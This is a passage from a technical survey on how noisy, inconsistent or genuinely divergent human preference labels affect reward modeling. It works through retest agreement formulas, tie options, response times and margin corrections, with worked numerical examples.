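Some papers on training methods report much higher error rates. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate that 39 percent of the samples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, have noisy labels. They estimate 48 percent for SHP, another dataset of human preferences, and 4 percent for HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. If 39 percent were a flip rate, margins would shrink to 22 percent of their size, and annotators would repeat their choices only 52 percent of the time.

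Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, software that compares each label with a trained classifier's predictions and flags the labels that look wrong. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to judge the responses again. A flag can mean that either the annotator or the classifier made a mistake.

Their method also evaluates each response separately, which can cause false alarms when the labels come from comparisons. If both responses to a question are excellent, the annotator still has to reject one. A classifier that is given only the rejected response may predict that it won, and the software then flags the label even though the annotator chose carefully. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half the labels, so the 48 percent for SHP may partly reflect how hard it is to predict from a single response whether it won.

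These noise rates also count disagreement between people as error. Pan and colleagues assume that each response has one true value and define noise as any label that differs from it. If 61 percent of people prefer a, 39 percent prefer b and everyone answers consistently, then 39 percent of the labels are noise by this definition. If a developer deleted them, the remaining labels would all favor a.

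Many researchers who study annotation reject the assumption of a single true label. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that people usually give their best judgment, and that their labels can differ because a text is ambiguous, they are unsure, they really disagree or several answers are correct. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives an example from MultiPref, a preference dataset, in which two annotators compared answers to whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer was no, and the other was that the question remains open. The annotators preferred different answers, and neither may have made a mistake.

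A low noise rate doesn't prove that annotators were careful either. If they all favour longer responses, a classifier can learn that pattern, and the software won't flag labels for fitting it.

### Labels without a preference

A flip rate assumes that the annotator has a stable preference and sometimes misreports it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no stable preference. They draw on a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were almost unrelated to the answers they had given months earlier. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form an opinion on the spot, and the wording of the question can influence it.

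Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate language models' responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on another occasion. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as having no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. The 25 cases are 57 percent of this sample, but that share can't be applied to all labels because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent.

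They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 17 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

The less consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. If these annotators were simply making more errors, this would be a real example of flip rates being related to preferences, which can reverse a majority. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent annotators could remove people with moderate views instead of people who make mistakes.

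Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging many labels to cancel random errors doesn't remove a bias toward leniency. They also argue against correcting the errors with a model that has separate noise levels for each annotator and question, because a response without any preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. They doubt that inattention explains the inconsistencies, because these also occurred among people who passed attention checks, and they varied with the content and wording of the prompts.

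They concede that comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably reflect stable preferences, and that someone who picks response a in 75 percent of contexts can have a weak preference worth training on. They leave open how common the problem is and whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

Their evidence is convincing for ratings but weaker for pairwise choices. A person who rates a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to a rude reply every time.

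The retest in the memory study fits their view and a flip rate of 0.2 equally well. If participants had firm preferences on 36 percent of the pairs and chose at random with even odds on the other 64 percent, they would also repeat their choice 68 percent of the time. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because all three answers would match 52 percent of the time under either one.

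The difference affects what the lottery represents. Coin flips by people without a preference leave the lead in votes unchanged on average, but flips by people who have preferences shrink it. People without a preference distort the result more when something irrelevant sways them all in the same direction. In the earlier example, 30 people prefer a, 10 prefer b and 60 flip coins, so a wins by 60 to 40 on average. If those 60 all pick b because it is longer, b wins by 70 to 30. They might well pick b again in a retest, which would make them look like people with a stable preference for b.

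## Measurements that separate inconsistency from disagreement

If half the public always prefers a and the other half always prefers b, a developer who collects one label per person will find that half the labels favour a. The result would be the same if nobody had a preference and everyone flipped a coin.

Person i picks a with probability P_i, and a label from a random person favours a with probability p, the average of all the P_i. Any two publics with the same average therefore produce the same distribution of labels. Variation between samples doesn't distinguish them either. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the share of a among m such labels has variance p(1 − p)/m, however the P_i differ between people.

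Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that if the average of P_i across people is p, its variance can be anything from 0 to p(1 − p). A share of 0.7 could come from people who each pick *a* 70 percent of the time (a variance of 0) or from a public in which 70 percent always pick *a* and the rest never do (a variance of 0.21). They also prove that if two publics have the same average, any test that uses single labels to tell them apart is wrong at least half the time about one of them, no matter how many labels it uses.

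### Asking the same person twice

Suppose people answer the same question twice, and their two answers are independent. Person i gives matching answers with probability P_i² + (1 − P_i)². Averaged over everyone, this gives

agreement with oneself = 1 − 2p + 2·E[P_i²],

where E[P_i²] is the average of P_i². Two different people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so

agreement between people = 1 − 2p + 2p².

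Subtracting leaves 2(E[P_i²] − p²), and the expression in brackets is the variance of P_i. Therefore

agreement with oneself − agreement between people = 2·Var(P_i).

In the evenly split public, people always agree with themselves, and two people agree half the time. These rates differ by 0.5, so the variance is 0.25, the largest possible. Coin-flippers agree with themselves and with each other half the time, so the variance is 0.

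For a mixed case, suppose 60 percent of people prefer a, 40 percent prefer b, and everyone has a flip rate of 0.2. Then P_i is 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, and 56 percent of labels favour a. People agree with themselves 68 percent of the time and with each other 50.7 percent of the time. The variance of P_i is half the difference, or 0.086. As in the memory study, self-agreement of 68 percent means that flips have shrunk the margin to 0.6 of its true size, so dividing the observed margin of 0.12 by 0.6 gives the true margin of 0.2.

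That last step assumes everyone has the same flip rate. The same figures could come from a public in which 24 percent firmly prefer a, 12 percent firmly prefer b and 64 percent choose at random with equal odds. In that case, a leads by 12 points, not 20. Even with four answers per person, all four would match for 41 percent of people if everyone had a flip rate of 0.2, and for 44 percent if 64 percent chose at random. Detecting that difference takes over a thousand people.

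With more than two possible labels, the difference between self-agreement and agreement between people equals the sum of the variances of each label's probability, so the method also works on classification tasks. In Abercrombie and colleagues' retest, different crowdworkers disagreed on 33.3 percent of labels, and the same worker's two answers differed on 25.8 percent. The remaining 7.5 points, less than a quarter of the disagreement, came from stable differences between people.

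The two agreement rates have to come from the same people and the same questions. For example, subtracting the agreement between Lv and colleagues' experts from the retest rate in the memory study would give a negative variance, which is impossible.

### What breaks the estimate

The formula fails if people remember their first answer. Suppose coin-flippers repeat their earlier answer half the time and flip again otherwise. They agree with themselves 75 percent of the time, so the formula gives a variance of 0.125, half that of a firmly split public. With perfect memory, their answers would be indistinguishable from those of a firmly split public. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a user's answers to a repeated pair can be perfectly correlated. A longer gap makes remembering less likely but gives people more time to change their minds.

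Real changes of mind lower self-agreement, so they look like inconsistency. If everyone prefers a on Monday and b on Friday, nobody repeats their answer, but any two people asked on the same day agree, so the estimated variance is −0.5. Comparing one person's Monday answer with another person's Friday answer removes this problem, because that agreement is also zero. But this only corrects for changes that the whole public shares. Someone who changes their mind for a good reason of their own still counts as inconsistent.

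Errors that people repeat, such as always mistaking length for quality, look like stable preferences. If each annotator always sees the two responses in the same order, annotators who have no preference and pick whichever comes first will also seem to have a stable one. If half of them see one response first and half see the other, they will appear to disagree with each other, so the developer should randomize the order for each repeat. Saravanan and colleagues therefore call the variance "persistent disagreement" and note that it can reflect different values or just different interpretations of the task.

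Small samples can also make people seem to agree more than they do. This happens when a developer calculates the agreement between people from an observed share, because that share varies by chance. With five labels on an evenly split pair, the estimated variance is too low by 0.05 on average, which is a fifth of the maximum variance. Counting agreements only between different people avoids this bias.

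### Two different comparisons per person

Inconsistency can also be estimated without asking anyone the same question twice, so annotators can't repeat an answer from memory. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use pairs of labels from one person answering two different questions. They train a model to predict the probability that someone picks a given response in each of two comparisons. They then give the model the same comparison twice, as if one person had answered it twice independently. The model's estimate is E[P_i²] for picking a both times and E[P_i(1 − P_i)] for picking a and then b. These add up to p, so the variance of P_i is E[P_i²] − p².

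Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct DPO. In a simulation with three equally common types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured two other kinds of response that had a higher average reward. The method needs no retest to estimate how much people stably differ, but the estimate depends on a model's generalization to a case that nobody labelled, so it should be checked against some real repeated judgments.

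In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove how much we can learn from two comparisons per person under stronger assumptions. They assume that each response has a list of numerical features, that each person has a weight for every feature, and that people prefer the response with the higher weighted sum. One comparison per person is enough to find the average weights, but not how much they vary between people. For example, if half the public has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite set, the public splits evenly on every comparison, whatever the weights are.

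Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights. For example, if the people who choose the longer response in one comparison usually choose the more formal one in another, then people who like longer responses also tend to like formal ones. A developer who knows the distribution can calculate the share of people who prefer either response in any pair, which is the preference probability under the share reading.

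Finding the distribution in practice could take an enormous number of people. With d features, the number of people enough to guarantee an accurate estimate of the average weights grows in proportion to d. For an estimate of how skewed the weights are, that number grows roughly as the 11th power of d if each person answers two comparisons, and as the square of d if each answers three.

The main proofs assume that people answer consistently. Ge and colleagues extend the results for multiple comparisons to random choices such as those in a Bradley-Terry model. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches similar conclusions for Bradley-Terry annotators. In both cases the developer has to know the form of the randomness beforehand, so these methods account for inconsistency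 but don't test whether it takes that form.

Ge and colleagues also show that a single question per person is enough if it asks whether the person strongly prefers one response. This works for almost any definition of "strongly", but everyone has to use the same one. Annotators who use rating scales differently will probably also differ in what they call a strong preference.

### Letting people mark a tie

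An "about equal" option shows how many people have no preference, and it needs only one answer from each. In the mixed case above, about 64 percent of people would mark a tie if most had no preference and had been answering at random, but few would if everyone had a preference and a flip rate of 0.2. Without this option, telling these two explanations apart would take over a thousand people answering four times each.

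But ties don't replace repeats, because a firmly split public and a public whose strong preferences change from hour to hour would both mark no ties. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats reveal the variance of P_i, that a tie option reveals the share without a preference, and that measuring both quantities requires both kinds of data. In their simulations, a program chose whether to average out the noise on a question, personalize the answer or ask people for more information. With single labels, it did little better than chance. With repeats alone it couldn't determine when to ask for more information, and with ties alone it couldn't determine when to personalize. It made all three decisions reliably only when it had both.

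Once the data contain ties, the preference model has to predict them. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model to do so. Someone who reads the probabilities as shares of people can use the tie option to identify whom to count as half a vote for each side. But people may also mark a tie because they can't compare the responses, object to both or want to finish quickly. A developer who needs to know the reason will have to offer more than one tie option.

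### Score distributions and reward ensembles

Some methods leave the labels as they are and change the model. In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning, in which a reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response. In one version the distribution is normal, with a mean m and a variance v, and

P(a over b) = Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(v(a) + v(b))).

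A wide distribution suggests that the value of a response depends on something missing from the data, such as whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. It doesn't show whether the missing factor is who was answering or when they answered. If all the means are equal, every probability is 0.5 whatever the variances are, so the labels can't show how wide the distributions should be.

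In 2025, Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira proposed training an ensemble of reward models to match the observed shares. If 60 percent of annotators prefer a to b, 60 percent of the ensemble should score a above b. The ensemble is then something like an electorate whose members each rank all the responses. But this approach assumes the share reading. If everyone prefers a and has a flip rate of 0.2, 20 percent of the ensemble will prefer b, even though no annotator does. The ensemble also can't match a table whose shares around a three-option cycle add up to more than 2, so a poor fit is evidence against the share reading.

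### Best-of-three questions

Asking people to pick the best of three responses shows more than asking about pairs. Someone who prefers b to c either ranks a above both or picks b as the best of the three, or else ranks a between them and also picks b. So

P(ranking a, b, c) = P(b over c) − P(b is best of three).

Best-of-three questions can therefore distinguish the two populations described earlier that both give 0.5 for every pair. Option b is never the best in the population split between the rankings (a, b, c) and (c, b, a), but it is the best a third of the time in the population spread evenly over all six rankings.

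*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the options' scores follow a joint normal distribution and proves that best-of-three choices can reveal how the scores are correlated, which pairwise choices can't do. The number of answers required grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is manageable for a short list of options but not for everything a language model could write.

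They tested the method by showing a model one user's ranking of four options and having it predict which of two others the user would prefer. In one simulation, where every option had the same average score, a model fitted to pairs was right 50 percent of the time and one fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79 percent. On real sushi rankings, the figures were 65 and 68 percent. A simpler model that ignored correlations reached 66 percent, so the practical benefit was small.

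The answers to these questions reveal the mix of rankings behind the table, but not whether it comes from different people or from one person on different occasions. A single person whose ranking alternates between a, b, c and c, b, a would give the same answers as the population split between those rankings. The same applies to full rankings of three responses, the "ternary preferences" in the subtitle of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper. A mood that lasts for one question affects the whole ranking, so it looks like a stable taste. The extra answers also don't change the maximal lottery, which depends only on pairwise comparisons.

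### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a clear preference. In the drift diffusion model described earlier, let v be the average rate at which evidence accumulates, positive for someone who prefers a, and let the thresholds be k and −k. With one unit of noise per unit of time,

- average choice (1 for a, −1 for b) = tanh(kv)
- average time = (k/v)·tanh(kv), or k² if v is 0.

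Dividing the average choice by the average time gives v/k, the strength of the person's preference relative to their threshold. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses this ratio to learn one person's preferences.

Response times can also distinguish people who disagree from people who have no preference and choose at random. Suppose k is 1 for everyone. If v is 2 for half the people and −2 for the other half, they take 0.48 units of time on average, while people with no preference take 1 unit.

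When people differ, dividing the pooled averages gives the wrong answer because slow people count for more. If half the people have a v of 2 and half have a v of −0.5, the average is 0.75, but the pooled ratio is only 0.36. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) addresses this problem by using choices and times together to estimate the average strength of preference across labelers. A developer who cares about average welfare could use that estimate directly. However, a few people with strong preferences can outweigh a majority in the estimate, so it doesn't show how many people prefer each option.

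The main difficulty is that people can answer quickly because they are careless, not only because they have a strong preference. Someone with no preference and a threshold of 0.69 takes 0.48 units on average, the same as someone with a strong preference and a threshold of 1. Response times also depend on how long the texts take to read. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore compares times only within the same annotator and between texts of similar length, which helped slightly on the MultiPref dataset.

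### Choosing a margin matrix

Someone who wants to compute a maximal lottery can correct the margins for flips, count each person's estimated preference once, or keep the raw averages. These can give very different results. Suppose again that 60 percent of people prefer a but pick it with a probability of only 0.55, while 40 percent prefer b and pick it with a probability of 0.95. With unlimited people, the estimated support for a is:

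| Method | Estimated share for a |
|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.35 |
| Correction with one flip rate for everyone | 0.24 |
| Correction with each person's true flip rate | 0.60 |
| Majority of five answers from each person | 0.36 |

Correcting with a single flip rate makes the estimate worse. People agree with themselves 66.5 percent of the time on average, which suggests that flips have shrunk the margin to 57 percent of its size. Dividing by 0.57 enlarges a margin that already has the wrong sign. Using one rate for every person and pair also scales all margins equally, so it can't change the maximal lottery. A useful correction has to allow flip rates to differ between pairs or between people.

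Correcting each person's labels separately gives the right headcount, but it requires knowing their flip rate, e. Each label counts for 1/(1 − 2e) votes, which is 10 votes for a careless supporter of a and 1.1 for a careful supporter of b. A few careless labels can therefore swing the result, and the developer needs about 60 times as many people as for an equally precise headcount of consistent voters. Flip rates near 0.5 affect the correction most and are also the hardest to measure. Someone with a flip rate of 0.45 gives the same answer twice 50.5 percent of the time, and it takes about 38,000 repeats to distinguish that from coin-flipping.

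The extra variance also affects the weights in a cycle. In the earlier example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a true margin of 0.4, and annotators have a flip rate of 0.45 on a and b alone. The expected result from 100 labels on that pair is 52 to 48, a margin of 0.04, and multiplying it by 10 restores the true margin. If chance makes the result 56 to 44, which is quite likely, the corrected margin is 1.2. Even if we cap it at 1, the lottery gives c 56 percent instead of a third. Without the correction, c would get 13 percent, which is also far from a third. Grouping similar pairs and estimating one flip rate per group reduces this variance, but introduces an error if flip rates differ within a group.

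Someone who wants a headcount would naturally count each person's estimated preference once. This requires annotator identities and several answers from each person on each pair. At a flip rate of 0.2, taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate to 0.10. At a flip rate of 0.45, reaching the same error rate takes about 160 answers per person, which is why five answers barely change the estimate in the table. A developer could instead infer each person's preference from their answers to related questions, but this risks attributing views to them that they don't hold. With either method, someone who leans very slightly toward one option gets a full vote, so it is useful to add a tie option.

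Raw averages need the least data, since one label per person is enough if the sample is representative. They suit a developer who wants strong preferences to count for more and believes that people answer inconsistently because their preferences are weak. However, *The Sign Estimator* argues that the standard way of fitting pooled labels gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

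Inconsistency can also come from tiredness or haste. A developer can check for this by including some pairs in which one response is clearly better. Annotators who often get those pairs wrong are probably careless, so their inconsistency on other pairs is weak evidence of how much they care which response is chosen.
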